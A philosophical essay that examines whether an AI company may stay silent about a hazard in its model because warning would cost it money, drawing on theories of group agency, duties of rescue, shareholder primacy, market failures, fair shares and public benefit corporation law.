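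Liam Murphy argues that it is unfair to ask more of people who do their fair share because others refuse to do theirs. If everyone did their share, he reasons, morality would rarely require anyone to give up what matters most to them. Most philosophers who write about group agents think that only individuals matter morally in themselves, so they would deny that we owe a company fairness for its own sake. Collins grants that holding two universities to different standards might be wrong. But equal treatment may be harsh for everyone, since it might mean requiring all oil companies to change their business and all AI developers to warn.

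Bernard Williams and Scheffler defend personal commitments more directly. Williams writes of projects that give someone a reason to live, and Scheffler appeals to each person's own point of view. Several philosophers reply that projects matter in this way only to conscious beings, which would rule out companies. Collins does not rely on this reply, because Williams and Scheffler are concerned with agency rather than feelings. Collins argues instead that a company has less control over its projects than a person, because its founders impose a way of making decisions on it from outside, whereas parents can only influence a child.

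This is the weakest of Collins's three replies. Companies revise their procedures, and nobody chooses the upbringing that shapes her convictions. Later in the same article, Collins argues that companies can change almost anything about themselves given time. The more freely a company can revise its goals, the more those goals seem to be its own. Collins could answer that founders also imposed the rules for making revisions, but people didn't choose their capacity for reflection either.

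### Berkey's argument from experience

Brian Berkey argued in 2019 that groups cannot complain that a moral requirement is too demanding, and his argument avoids this difficulty. He denies that members' complaints add up to one large complaint. If a thousand employees each lose $100, nobody has suffered a loss of $100,000, because the company cannot experience anything. For the same reason, he thinks the company cannot complain on its own behalf.

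Collins agrees with Berkey's conclusion but differs on several points. Collins objects to relying on members' complaints because members and groups are distinct agents, whatever either experiences. Berkey briefly considers whether a single member's complaint might be enough, and replies that one person's sacrifice will never be out of proportion to the good a group can do. Collins thinks this assumes that the limit on sacrifice rises with the good at stake, when it might be a fixed limit that no duty can exceed. Collins also explains that some duties seem too demanding for groups because the groups are unable to carry them out, and Berkey offers no similar explanation.

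For companies, Berkey's argument seems the stronger of the two. Suppose a company could save two strangers only by closing down. Most people would hesitate to say that it must, but they are probably thinking of the people the closure would hurt. So suppose also that every employee immediately gets an equally good job, investors recover their money in full, and customers get the same service elsewhere. It is then hard to see what would justify letting the strangers die. A person, by contrast, would still be permitted to save herself instead of the two strangers even if nobody depended on her or would miss her. Her permission doesn't depend on other people's losses, whereas the company's supposed permission seems to.

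Someone who thinks that agency matters in itself, even without experience, will not accept this, but they have to explain why a company's agency protects it from a duty to warn and doesn't entitle it to vote.

### Inability instead of excessive demands

Collins explains the apparent limits on groups' duties by the principle that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. A group's way of making decisions and its most basic goals limit what it can do at a given time. If friends form a basketball team and decide everything by consensus, the team cannot take up knitting blankets this afternoon. It would first have to agree to change its purpose, which might make it a different group. In a large company or a state, a comparable change may take months or years.

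Such limits seldom last, because most groups have rules for changing their own rules and goals. There may be rare exceptions, such as a constitution that describes the group's purposes as "including but not limited to" some goal, which on a literal reading the group can never drop. Usually a group that cannot do something now can take steps that will let it do so later. If the act will still be worth doing then, the group has to start taking those steps.

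Collins explains the gallery and petrol station cases this way. The gallery probably cannot become a source of poverty relief within weeks, and the station cannot start selling sustainable energy tomorrow. We notice this and wrongly infer that they could never have such duties. Collins adds that we may also be thinking of how the change would burden the owners or staff as private individuals.

The explanation works better for the petrol station. A couple who have spent thirty years building up the business might lose their income and their life's work, and they can complain about that on their own behalf. It also matters that another station would soon replace theirs, but for a different reason, which is that their sacrifice would achieve little. Many people will find Collins's conclusion about the gallery too harsh, since they think a gallery may go on showing art for decades while others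 go hungry. Singer's own explanation may help. He says that using the gallery's funds for the poor would breach its founding documents and could provoke lawsuits from past donors. The donors gave money for art, so they may have a claim on how the gallery spends it. A defender of Collins can also say that the gallery's art benefits the public. Both reasons concern the donors or the public rather than the gallery itself. Collins does not have to show that the gallery must give its money away, only that if it is excused, the reason is not that giving would ask too much of the gallery.

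Collins argues that a company can't escape its duties by running itself so that moral reasons never reach the people who make decisions. Such a company is like a racist colleague who doesn't see his racism as something to correct. He may be unable to get rid of it today, but he is still obliged to become less racist over time. ExxonMobil likewise cannot object that its purpose is to sell oil. Its ventures into biofuels, wind and solar power suggest that its more basic purpose is to supply energy, which it could do without oil.

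A company's inability to warn matters mainly when time is short. Suppose three committees at an AI company must approve any public statement, each meets once a month, and criminals will exploit a flaw within two days. The company may be unable to warn people in time. But if it tests dangerous systems, it could have foreseen the need for a faster procedure, and failing to create one may itself be a breach of duty. Collins also holds that when a group cannot act, others nearby, including the group's own members acting outside their roles, may acquire obligations. So an engineer who knows about the flaw and can telephone the people at risk might have to do so without waiting for the committees.

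### The case for treating companies like people

Collins had earlier defended a rather different position. In *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015) argue that groups and individuals have the same kinds of obligation, which bind them equally strongly. They consider one reason to ask less of groups, which is that people create a group to pursue particular ends, so it seems too much to tell an oil company to stop looking for oil. They also consider a reason to ask more, which is that a group doesn't feel despair when it loses its purpose.

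Collins and Lawford-Smith think neither reason separates groups from individuals. People also have ends that define them, such as being a devoted parent or an excellent teacher. Some people do not feel losses they ought to feel, and groups have members who feel the group's losses. If a football club or a church abandoned its basic aims, many of its members would be miserable. They therefore conclude that a well-functioning group, like a well-functioning person, has some ends that morality cannot override.

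They also answer a worry about double counting, that someone who has already given as much to charity as morality can require may have to pay again because her state or church has a duty to help. They deny that her individual duties always come first, since a group's duty may matter much more than, say, her promise to meet a friend for lunch. A group would lose its duty, or be excused from it, only if all of its members had reached their limits through duties that take priority, which is unlikely for a large company and its shareholders.

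Collins answers much of this in a later article. Collins and Lawford-Smith cite Cullity when they say that morality may not thwart a person's defining ends, but Collins later argues that Cullity's reasoning doesn't extend to groups. Also, the misery of football supporters is a loss to the supporters, not to the club.

Even if the earlier view is right and morality protects a company's defining ends, the example company still has no excuse. After losing $2.5 billion, it would be worth $497.5 billion and could go on developing AI much as before. It would have a complaint only if the warning forced it to give up its basic purpose, or if it claimed that its basic purpose was never to lose money. Few people would accept that claim, because it would protect the company against almost every duty that costs money.

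### What people owe to organisations

People often talk as if they owed things to organisations. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group Agents and Moral Status* (2021), imagine someone who promises the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme and then does nothing. He seems to have wronged the university. A successful lawyer who grew up in an orphanage seems to owe it gratitude, even if all the staff who looked after her have left. These cases might suggest that an organisation matters morally in itself and can object when a duty would damage it.

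Other cases suggest the opposite. Goldman Sachs has no right to vote, and Standard Oil had no right to life weighty enough that a court should have refused to break it up. Lovett and Riedener argue that the obvious theories cannot explain both sets of cases. If agency were enough to give organisations claims on us, Goldman Sachs should have a claim to vote. If organisations could have claims only by having welfare, and they had none, we would owe Oxford nothing.

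They argue that we owe nothing to the organisations themselves, which aren't conscious and so have no welfare. But people have an interest in willingly taking part in something that a group does well. Running a good restaurant with friends is worth more than running one alone and seeing friends at weekends. Breaking your promise to Oxford makes it harder for its members to succeed together. The same interest explains why it would be wrong to break up Nike for little reason.

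This means employees can suffer a loss that doesn't appear in a company's accounts. People who have spent years building an AI system may mind seeing the company humiliated even if they keep their jobs and pay. For Lovett and Riedener, however, an interest creates a claim only if it is legitimate and much weightier than the competing legitimate interests. John D. Rockefeller's interest in his great project did not outweigh the interests of the customers whom Standard Oil overcharged and the competitors it drove out of business. An engineer's interest in shared success is even less likely to outweigh a stranger's interest in escaping serious harm. The engineer's interest may not be legitimate at all if the success depends on keeping the stranger ignorant of the danger.

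### Whether a company may stand by

Some writers on business ethics defend companies more generally. They argue that the world has so many serious problems that any company with a bystander's duties would quickly ruin itself, so companies must be free to ignore harm they did not cause. Dubbink (2016), in *The Bystander in Commercial Life*, rejects this argument by distinguishing a duty of beneficence from a duty of rescue.

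Beneficence requires you to take other people's needs seriously, but it leaves you to decide when and how to help. You may walk past a particular beggar, as long as you don't make it a policy never to help anyone. Because of this discretion, Dubbink thinks the duty cannot be too demanding. A duty of rescue, by contrast, requires you to act now. It applies when someone's basic needs are at stake, and it normally requires only a small sacrifice. You must also realise that harm will follow unless you yourself act now, a condition Dubbink calls "subjective urgency". A bystander who sees someone drowning in a pond meets this condition, but someone who reads about child labour does not, because the problem is so large that no single step would make a noticeable difference. She has a duty of beneficence towards the victims, but not a duty of rescue.

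An AI developer could use this distinction to resist some demands. It has no duty of rescue to end all fraud involving AI. But if it learns that criminals are about to exploit a flaw in its own product, and it can warn the affected customers the same day, it is much more like the bystander at the pond.

Dubbink also argues that a company can have a duty to help even if it isn't exceptionally well placed to do so. The business ethicist Tom Dunfee had argued that pharmaceutical companies had a duty of rescue during the AIDS epidemic because of their unique abilities. He compared them to an allergy specialist who happens to be carrying medicine at a children's farm when bees sting several children. Dubbink replies that the other adults at the farm must do something too, even if they only telephone parents or calm the children. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows less about a hazard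 than its rivals may still have to pass on what it knows.

Dubbink leaves open whether organisations are moral agents, but says that they can be bystanders if they are. It is therefore unclear how the limit of a small sacrifice applies to them. In Dubbink's liberal framework, duties to others have limits because each moral agent has a right to lead an ordinary life. Someone who sells flowers from a stall has such a life, but a company worth $500 billion doesn't. Its managers have ordinary lives, but issuing a warning will rarely prevent them from leading those lives.

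### When a warning would end the company

A loss of $2.5 billion would not threaten the example company, but it would destroy a start-up worth $2 billion. If companies have no protected interest in continuing, the start-up cannot object on its own behalf that no duty can require it to end itself. Collins accepts this in an extreme case, arguing that if the mafia can dissolve itself over time, we should demand that it do so, although no duty could be more demanding. Lovett and Riedener would add that destroying a company still needs a good reason. Preventing serious harm to others is a good reason.

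The start-up might instead say that it is unable to warn because it would not survive doing so. But it can still give the warning, since it needs to exist only long enough to tell people. It has a better argument if the warning would be useless without six months of repairs and its money would run out after one month. Even then, although it couldn't finish the repairs, it could still warn people and give another firm or a government the information needed to finish them.

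The remaining claim is that the start-up's closure would harm third parties. Employees would lose their jobs, investors would lose savings, and customers might lose a service they depend on. Some of these harms may be serious. If a hospital uses the start-up's product to monitor patients, a sudden closure could kill someone. The company would then have a strong reason to tell the hospital first and help it find a replacement, and perhaps to delay a public statement for a few days. Another firm might also buy the product and keep it running after the start-up closed.

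We can tell which claim a company is making by asking whether a government official could give the same reason for keeping quiet, as an official worried about the hospital's patients could. If the company has no agent-relative permission, it can give that reason no more weight than an impartial official would, even when the reason is its employees' jobs. An individual employee may have her own complaint about what the duty requires of her, but such complaints do not add up to a larger one held by the company.

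### When the company has a safety mission

Some AI companies say that they exist to make AI safe. Such a company might argue that it must survive to do this work, and that it is therefore allowed to keep quiet about a hazard if a warning would ruin it.

If the company means that its mission deserves protection because it is the company's deepest goal, it is asking for protection that Collins denies to every group's goals. The argument is also odd for this company to make, because a company whose goal is safety advances that goal when it warns people of a danger, even if it loses money. Likewise, a costly campaign for justice was no sacrifice for the organisation whose only goal was justice.

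The company more plausibly means that its future work will protect people, who will be worse off if the company fails. This is a claim about third parties, and it could be true. Suppose a warning has a 90% chance of protecting 1,000 people, so it protects 900 on average. The company says that its research could protect 10,000 people in the future. If the warning has a 20% chance of ruining the company, and there is a 10% chance that the research would have succeeded and that nobody else would have done it, silence protects 200 people on average, so the company should warn. If the chances were both 50% instead of 20% and 10%, silence would protect 2,500 on average, and the company would have a serious argument for it.

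The argument therefore depends on estimates that the company has an incentive to inflate. Its researchers could continue their work elsewhere if it closed, and it could publish their results before then. The claim that a less careful rival would take its place also needs evidence. Even if the more favourable figures were right, people who think in terms of rights would say that the company must not trade the safety of the 1,000 people in danger now for benefits to strangers later.

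## Lost revenue and shareholder returns

If a company has no complaint of its own, a loss of $2.5 billion matters only because of how it affects people, such as shareholders, employees and customers. One can infer very little from the total about what each of them would lose.

### Who bears the loss

The warning takes 0.5% off the value of every share, so someone with $1,000 in the company loses $5:

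| Shareholder | Amount in the company | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small saver | $1,000 | $5 |
| Pension saver with $200,000, 2% of it in the company | $4,000 | $20 |
| Engineer whose pay has included shares | $2 million | $10,000 |
| Founder | $20 billion | $100 million |

A share price can easily move by 0.5% in an ordinary afternoon. The founder loses far more than the others, but she still has $19.9 billion and can presumably afford everything she needs. None of the four is in the position of Bob in Barry and Øverland's example, who stood to lose the house that held most of his savings. The engineer would be closer to Bob's position if the warning halved the company's value and her shares were all she had.

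Share options can magnify a loss. Suppose an employee has the right to buy shares at $99 when they trade at $100. If she used it today, she would make $1 a share. If the share price fell by 0.5% first, she would make 50 cents, half as much.

Almost any loss looks small when divided among enough people. If the company spent $2.5 billion to spare one stranger a broken leg, the saver would still lose only $5, but the money would be badly spent. So the $5 figure rebuts only the objection that the saver would lose too much. The full $2.5 billion still counts when judging whether the warning does enough good to justify its cost.

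### What employees stand to lose

Employees can lose much more than savers, because most people have only one job, while a saver can spread her money over hundreds of companies. If a warning leads the company to dismiss fifty salespeople, each loses her income, and in the United States she may also lose her health insurance or her right to stay in the country.

The company's value is a poor measure of these losses. If the company dismisses its salespeople, it saves their wages, which lowers the measured cost of the warning even though the salespeople are probably the people the warning hurts most.

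The salespeople's losses count, but the company can make up for much of them. If each salesperson earns $200,000, a year's pay for all fifty comes to $10 million, or 0.4% of what the warning costs. A company that says it kept quiet to protect jobs therefore has to explain why it could not have kept the staff on or paid them properly when they left. Money won't replace everything a person loses with a job she liked, but losing a job and receiving a year's pay is seldom as bad as the serious harm that the warning would prevent.

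### Friedman's objection

Someone who defends staying silent may accept that each shareholder loses little but still argue that managers have no right to impose the loss. Taking $5 each from millions of people without asking them would be theft, even if they barely missed it.

*A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) gives the best-known version of this argument. An executive works for the company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom. If he reduces their returns for a social goal, he is "spending someone else's money for a general social interest". A sole owner may do as he likes because the money is his, but the executive is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the proceeds. Governments also tax and spend, but voters, legislatures and courts control them, and nobody elected the executive. He probably doesn't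 know how to achieve the goal either, since running a company well doesn't make him an expert on, for example, inflation.

Friedman was arguing against companies holding down prices to fight inflation, cutting pollution by more than the law or their own interest requires, and hiring the long-term unemployed instead of better-qualified workers. His argument is much weaker against a warning. An AI company may know little about inflation, but it probably knows more than anyone else about a hazard in its own model. Shareholders who care about a cause can spend their own money on it, as Friedman points out, but they cannot warn anyone about a hazard they have never heard of.

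Friedman accepts spending that serves a company's long-run interest, such as paying for amenities in a town where it needs to attract workers. When the example company's hazard has more than a 42% chance of emerging anyway, warning is more profitable, so his doctrine would require it. He also says companies must compete "without deception or fraud". A company that advertises a model as safe when it knows otherwise breaks this rule, and its shareholders have no claim to what it earns by doing so.

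If the company has never made a claim about safety, its silence may not be deception. Friedman would then have to say whether ethical custom requires a warning. He doesn't say what ethical custom includes, but it seems likely to include a duty of easy rescue, since almost everyone accepts one.

Other critics attack Friedman's premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* reports their replies that shareholders own stock rather than the company itself, and that managers never promised to run the company in any particular way. The main rival view, stakeholder theory, is that managers should balance the interests of everyone with a stake in the company, including employees, customers and suppliers. This doesn't settle the matter either, because stakeholder theorists disagree about who has a stake, and a stranger whom a criminal might defraud with the company's model has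 never dealt with the company. More usefully, the encyclopedia points out that both views concern a company's aims. Neither plausibly allows managers to pursue those aims by immoral means, so we still have to work out what morality requires of them.

### Rodin's two kinds of duty

David Rodin offers a more careful defence of managers in *The ownership model of business ethics* (2005). He separates minimal moral obligations, which come from justice and people's rights, from maximal ones, which include duties of aid and beneficence. Minimal obligations bind everybody, but maximal ones can change with social arrangements such as the one between owners and managers, so an owner may have a duty to help people when her manager has none.

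On this view, whether the managers must warn depends heavily on where the hazard came from, even when strangers face the same danger. If the company's own model is about to injure people, those people can plausibly claim that the company would violate their rights by letting it happen, and the managers must warn them whatever the shareholders lose. If the company has only discovered a flaw in another firm's software, warning looks more like aid, and under Rodin's division the managers may be free not to warn.

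In the second case, the shareholders may have a duty to help but don't know about the flaw, while the managers know about it but are supposedly exempt. If so, people may be hurt without warning because the owners hired someone else to look after their money.

### What shareholders may ask of their managers

Mejia (2021), in *Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals?*, closes this gap while keeping the idea that managers act for shareholders. He starts from the old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. If it would be wrong for a shareholder to do something, it is also wrong for her to have a manager do it for her. Managers should therefore ask what *moral* shareholders would want from them, which may differ from what the actual shareholders want.

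In *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy*, Mejia (2019) argues that managers take on the moral duties that leave shareholders no choice, but not necessarily those, like charity, that let each person decide when and how to help. This view falls between two others. Friedman and his followers require little more of managers than obeying the law, keeping contracts and avoiding deception, theft and coercion, while other writers give managers every moral duty that shareholders have.

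The later article explains the difference by separating discretion from latitude. You have *discretion* if your own inclinations can justify passing up a particular chance to help. You have *latitude* if you can choose among many ways of helping, including when to help and whom. Suppose you overhear a lost traveller asking for directions in a language that nobody else nearby speaks. You have discretion because you may sometimes walk on, though it would be callous never to stop. But if you do help, you have little latitude, because you have to give this person directions now. If you decide to cook dinner for a neighbour with a new baby, you have some latitude, because you can do it this week or next.

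Charity leaves people some choice about whom to help and how much to give. One shareholder may prefer to help children and another the elderly, and a rich shareholder should give more than a poor one. A manager who gives away the company's money makes these choices for the shareholders, so Mejia thinks managers need not do so, and sometimes must not, unless the shareholders have agreed. They may agree by buying shares in a company that advertises its giving.

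Rescue is different because shareholders may be able to help only through the company. In Mejia's example, an earthquake leaves thousands of people in need of blood. Only one company has the supplies and the network of medical workers to reach them, and it can help at little cost. Blood donated by a shareholder herself would not arrive in time. Moral shareholders would want the manager to act, so the manager's duty to act comes from her duty to them.

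Mejia's argument is open to two objections. First, asking what imaginary moral shareholders want tells us nothing new, since we have already assumed that they want whatever morality requires. This seems right, but it doesn't damage the argument much, because Mejia only has to show that acting for shareholders is no excuse. Second, ordinary shareholders don't know about the hazard, and a duty of rescue normally falls on someone who realises that others are in danger. But the manager does know, and a shareholder who would have to speak if she knew what the manager knows cannot reasonably want the manager to keep quiet.

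### Whether a warning is a perfect duty of rescue

Mejia calls a duty of rescue *perfect* when it allows neither discretion nor latitude. He finds four features in the pond case that together remove discretion: the victim faces grave harm, the rescuer sacrifices little, she can help, and she is uniquely placed to do so.

The example company easily meets the conditions about harm and ability. It is also uniquely placed to help if nobody else knows of the hazard. It may not be if a rival knows too, but Mejia doesn't insist on this condition. He notes that Barbara Herman would require only that the victim has a fundamental need and the rescuer makes no significant sacrifice, while Karen Stohr looks for a large disproportion between the costs and benefits of helping.

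Sacrifice is the difficult condition. Mejia says that a rescue involving significant legal or reputational risks may become discretionary, and a public warning about one's own product usually involves both. The company could also argue that $2.5 billion is far too large a sacrifice for its duty to be perfect. But in the earthquake case, Mejia infers from the company's small loss that its shareholders also lose little. With a larger company, the two losses can differ in size, since $2.5 billion would be an enormous item in any budget even though the saver loses $5. If managers act for shareholders, then shareholders' losses are the better measure of the sacrifice, and by that measure the warning is a perfect duty or very close to one.

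A company can often choose between a private letter, a confidential report and a public statement, but this choice is much narrower than a donor's because the hazard determines who needs help and roughly when, and some of the methods won't work. The reason for leaving charity to shareholders doesn't apply either, since a shareholder can't give this warning herself, and the company therefore takes no choice from her by giving it.

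Even if the duty is discretionary, the company cannot do nothing. Mejia considers Merck's drug for river blindness, a disease that threatened 85 million people, most of whom could not pay for treatment. Merck decided to give the drug away for as long as people needed it. Mejia thinks Merck may have had discretion about this, because other firms could also have made the drug, but that it had no discretion to stop them. If Merck did not want to supply the drug itself, it had to give up its patent or let others produce it, which would have cost it very little.

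A company that finds a public statement too expensive may still have a strict duty to tell a government or another developer, provided that this would help. In the example company's case it wouldn't, because only a public statement would work. Mejia suggests that, among discretionary rescues, managers may favour those that fit the company's financial goals, since nearly all shareholders want a return. He adds that a grave enough need can override this preference. The company would therefore need a better reason for staying silent than that a warning doesn't suit its strategy.

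Mejia also thinks managers owe some help to employees and long-standing business partners. For example, if a loyal supplier's warehouse floods, a decent company may give the supplier a few extra days to fill an order. This reasoning extends easily to helping salespeople who lose their jobs because of a warning the company had to give.

### Investors and the personal sphere

Hussain (2012), in *Corporations, Profit Maximization and the Personal Sphere*, gives investors a more sympathetic defence than Friedman does. On this defence, morality leaves each of us a personal sphere for our own projects, which include starting companies and investing in them. If you may spend an evening learning the piano instead of raising money for famine relief, you and your friends may also set up a company to make money.

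Hussain argues against the economist Michael Jensen, who held that all firms should maximise their long-run value because this maximises social welfare. Hussain thinks this rule would absurdly require the Metropolitan Museum of Art to sell shares and charge for admission. It would also forbid a small bank from accepting lower profits to help minority families buy homes, even if its shareholders, managers and employees all agreed. Hussain thinks people should be free to decide what their companies are for, whether that is profit or something else.

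Buying shares doesn't give an investor a larger personal sphere than she had before. She might use the same argument to defend silence, since she invested her savings for her own purposes and a duty to warn takes some of them for other people's. But Hussain is arguing against the demand that people always do whatever is best for everyone. He describes one version of the personal sphere, which he associates with Kant, in which people may pursue their own ends as long as they respect others' rights and help when they can do so at reasonable cost. Under that version, the investor would have to ruin a $5 umbrella to pull a child out of the pond, even on her day off.

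### Sales that depend on buyers' ignorance

The $2.5 billion includes $0.5 billion in sales to buyers who would do without the product if they knew about the hazard. It seems odd for the company to cite these lost sales as a cost of warning them. A butcher who sells bad meat will lose customers if he tells them, but we wouldn't accept that as a reason for not telling them.

Joseph Heath's market failures approach explains why. As *The Corporation's Place in Society* (Rauterberg, 2016) describes it, managers may generally serve their shareholders, but not by exploiting a market failure, in which a market allocates goods inefficiently. In such cases a company can make its shareholders richer without making society better off.

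Suppose a company uses labour and computing power worth $70 to make a product that it sells for $100, for a profit of $30. If buyers value the product at $100 or more, the profit is a sign that the company has turned its resources into something more valuable. Now suppose the buyers don't know about a hazard, and would value the product at only $60 if they did. The company still makes $30, but only because the buyers are mistaken, and it has turned $70 worth of resources into something worth $60. Something similar happens when the hazard threatens strangers, because neither the buyer nor the company pays for the harm to them.

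Jensen's case for profit doesn't help the company here. According to Hussain, it assumes no externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside the sale. It also treats what people are willing to pay for a product as a sign of how much it benefits them, which is hard to believe when they don't know it is dangerous.

One objection to Heath is that companies profit from ignorance all the time. A shop doesn't have to tell its customers that the same kettle is cheaper across the road. If all such profit were illegitimate, hardly any business could count its losses honestly. But a customer can check the price across the road, and if she doesn't, she overpays for a kettle that works. A buyer usually cannot discover a hazard that the company found in a private test. She is also mistaken about what she is buying, and the mistake may injure her or someone else.

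A better objection is that correcting one mistake does not always make a market work better when others remain. Some buyers will overreact to the warning. A hospital might stop using a diagnostic system because of a small risk, go back to a slower method and miss more tumours. Other buyers may still value the product at $80, which is more than it costs to make, but leave because the price is $100. Both lost sales are wasteful, and the company may fairly mention them. It can also try to prevent them by explaining how large the risk is or lowering the price.

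The objection therefore allows the company to cite part of the $0.5 billion, but it does not support the company's principle. If $0.1 billion comes from buyers who overestimate the danger, the company may cite that much. Buyers would have kept the remaining $0.4 billion if they had known what the company knew. Excluding that amount reduces the loss the company can cite to $2.1 billion and the saver's share of it to $4.20. Customers who would move to a rival raise further questions about competition.

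Heath's reasoning also applies to employees. A salesperson whose commission depends on customers not knowing about a hazard has no right to keep earning it. She may still have a claim to help finding other work, especially if nobody told her about the hazard either.

### What US law allows directors to do

Executives sometimes say that the law requires them to put shareholders first. This is partly true in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Courts there still say that directors owe duties to "the corporation and its shareholders", but according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, recent decisions have favoured the shareholders when the distinction affected the outcome. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), for example, a Delaware court struck down a measure that the controlling shareholders of the website Craigslist had defended as preserving its public-service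 culture.

In practice, directors have a lot of freedom. Loewenstein (2021), in *Shareholder Primacy and Moral Obligation*, explains that courts almost never overrule directors who say a decision served the corporation's interests, unless the decision had no rational basis. Some states also have "other-constituency" laws, which expressly let directors consider employees, consumers, suppliers and local communities. Rhee (2010), in *Crisis, rescue, and corporate social responsibility under American corporate law*, finds that well-established doctrines can protect boards when shareholders sue them for helping the public in a crisis.

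A board that wants to warn people can usually find a reason that serves shareholders, such as that customers will trust the company more or that a later scandal would cost more than a warning now. The law is more awkward for a board that believes silence would be profitable and says it is warning people only because it is right. Rogge (2021) argues in *Humanity Constrains Loyalty* that human rights limit what directors owe to shareholders, so loyalty would not require directors to treat other people's rights merely as a means to higher returns. This is a proposed way to understand directors' duties, and a cautious board would probably still mention the company's reputation.

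### Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, which makes the excuse weaker. In Delaware, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. State law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Those people include the ones its model might injure. The directors can still consider what shareholders would lose, but they can't claim that the law requires them to consider only shareholders.

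Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors may therefore weigh a fall in the company's value against the harm a warning would prevent. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. This should make the directors less afraid of investors who would prefer silence.

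OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The terms it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California go further than the ordinary rule. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. If a decision about whether to warn of a hazard counts as a question of safety or security, as it normally should, the board cannot cite lower returns as a reason for staying silent.

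The public benefit corporation also answers much of Friedman's objection. He accepted that owners may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital, and that its managers should pursue that purpose. People who invest in a public benefit corporation know, or could easily find out, that its directors will not always put returns first. Hussain's small bank has the same defence. Even investors who may have bought shares before the company changed its form can't claim that managers must ignore everyone else.

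The law helps the people at risk less than its wording suggests. Directors satisfy the balancing requirement if they are informed and disinterested and a sensible person could approve their decision. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement, so someone who was never warned and owns no shares cannot. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would cost $10 billion in a company worth $500 billion. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough.

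## Competitive position

A company that says a warning would damage its competitive position may mean that it would lose customers to rivals, that it's unfair for one company to be worse off for speaking up while others keep quiet, or that a less careful company would take the lead and put the public in danger. These complaints need separate answers, because a company could be wrong about losing customers and still be right about the danger to the public.

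### Customers who move to a rival

The example company would lose $1.0 billion of its value because some customers would move to rivals. If the rivals have slightly higher costs, and so make less on each sale, they might gain only $0.8 billion. In that case, $0.2 billion would be lost overall, and the other $0.8 billion would pass from the company's shareholders to those of its rivals.

Collins's test counts only the gains and losses of the rescuer and the people in need, so it would leave out the rivals' gain. But if the company is not permitted to favour itself, it has to view the loss as an impartial official would. The official has no reason to care which developer makes a sale, so she would count only the $0.2 billion.

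Many shareholders are in a similar position. A saver with $1,000 in the company loses $2 through these lost sales. If she holds her shares through a fund that owns the same fraction of the rivals, she gets $1.60 back. The founder, who owns 4% of the company and perhaps nothing in its rivals, loses $40 million, so she has a much stronger motive than most shareholders to call the loss unacceptable.

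A company that stays silent about a hazard also takes sales from its rivals. When a rival's product is free of the hazard, some customers would have chosen it had they known what the company knows. The company can't fairly cite the loss of those sales as a reason not to warn, for the same reason that it can't cite the loss of sales to buyers who would have bought nothing had they been warned.

The company has a better complaint if the rival's product has the same hazard and the rival says nothing. Customers then go to the trouble of switching without becoming safer, and the company loses business for being honest. If it has evidence that similar models probably have the same weakness, it can reduce this loss by saying so in its warning. It can also arrange for all the affected developers to publish together. But even if it does neither, most of the money it loses is only transferred to the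 rival.

The loss the company could cite was already down to $2.1 billion, because sales that depended on buyers' ignorance were excluded. Subtracting the rivals' gain of $0.8 billion leaves at most $1.3 billion.

### Murphy's fair shares

A company might accept a loss from warning of a hazard if its rivals bore similar losses, but consider it unfair to lose money while they profit from saying nothing. This complaint applies even if the money goes to those rivals instead of disappearing.

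Murphy's view of fairness offers some support. He holds that you owe only what you would owe if everyone else did their duty. If a million people could end a famine by giving $1,000 each, and half of them refuse, you still owe $1,000 rather than $2,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects mainly to your duty becoming more onerous because other people neglect theirs, and he would object even if you could easily afford the extra $1,000.

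Murphy's fair-share view doesn't help a company that is the only one able to warn, because that company would have to give the whole warning even if everyone did their duty. The encyclopedia points out that the view gives no relief in such cases. Taken alone, the view would even require you to die to save two drowning strangers if nobody else could save them.

A developer's excuse for silence is not much stronger when five developers each find the same flaw in their own models. Each has to warn people about its own model, and the other four's silence doesn't give it more models to warn about.

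However, rivals' silence does make the company's warning more expensive. Suppose $0.9 billion of the $1.0 billion would go to rivals whose models have the same flaw. If all of them warned customers too, customers would gain nothing by switching to them, and the example company would lose about $1.6 billion instead of $2.5 billion. The company could use Murphy's reasoning to argue that it shouldn't have to bear the extra $0.9 billion, which it loses only because its rivals are failing in their duty.

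A company cannot give 64% of a warning, so it has to bear the extra loss or leave people in danger. Victor Tadros and others have raised an objection to Murphy that applies here. Suppose you and another person could save someone's life for $20 in total, and the other person refuses to pay his $10. On Murphy's view, you have no duty to spend the $20. Most people would say that you should save the life and then try to get $10 from him.

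When an extra $10 would save a life, it is hard to accept that refusing to pay it would be callous but not a breach of duty, as a defender of Murphy could say. The defender could more plausibly say that the objection works only because $10 is a small sum, unlike $0.9 billion. But a saver with $1,000 in the company would lose an extra $1.80. If the size of the sum matters, it is odd to look only at the company's total and ignore what each person pays.

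### Taking up the slack

In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller gives a more moderate account of what you owe when others refuse to help. He regards rescue as a duty of justice, so the victim has a right to it and other people may use reasonable force to make the rescuer act. For example, if you can't swim and a strong swimmer on the beach is ignoring someone drowning, you may threaten to throw his expensive camera into the sea.

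When several people could help, Miller thinks the duty belongs first to the group, which must divide it fairly. He compares this to two unrelated people, Ben and Charles, who borrow a car and accidentally damage it. Each owes half the cost of the repair, and if Ben refuses to pay, Charles doesn't have to pay Ben's half. Similarly, if five people could each save one of five swimmers and four of them walk away, justice requires the fifth to save only one.

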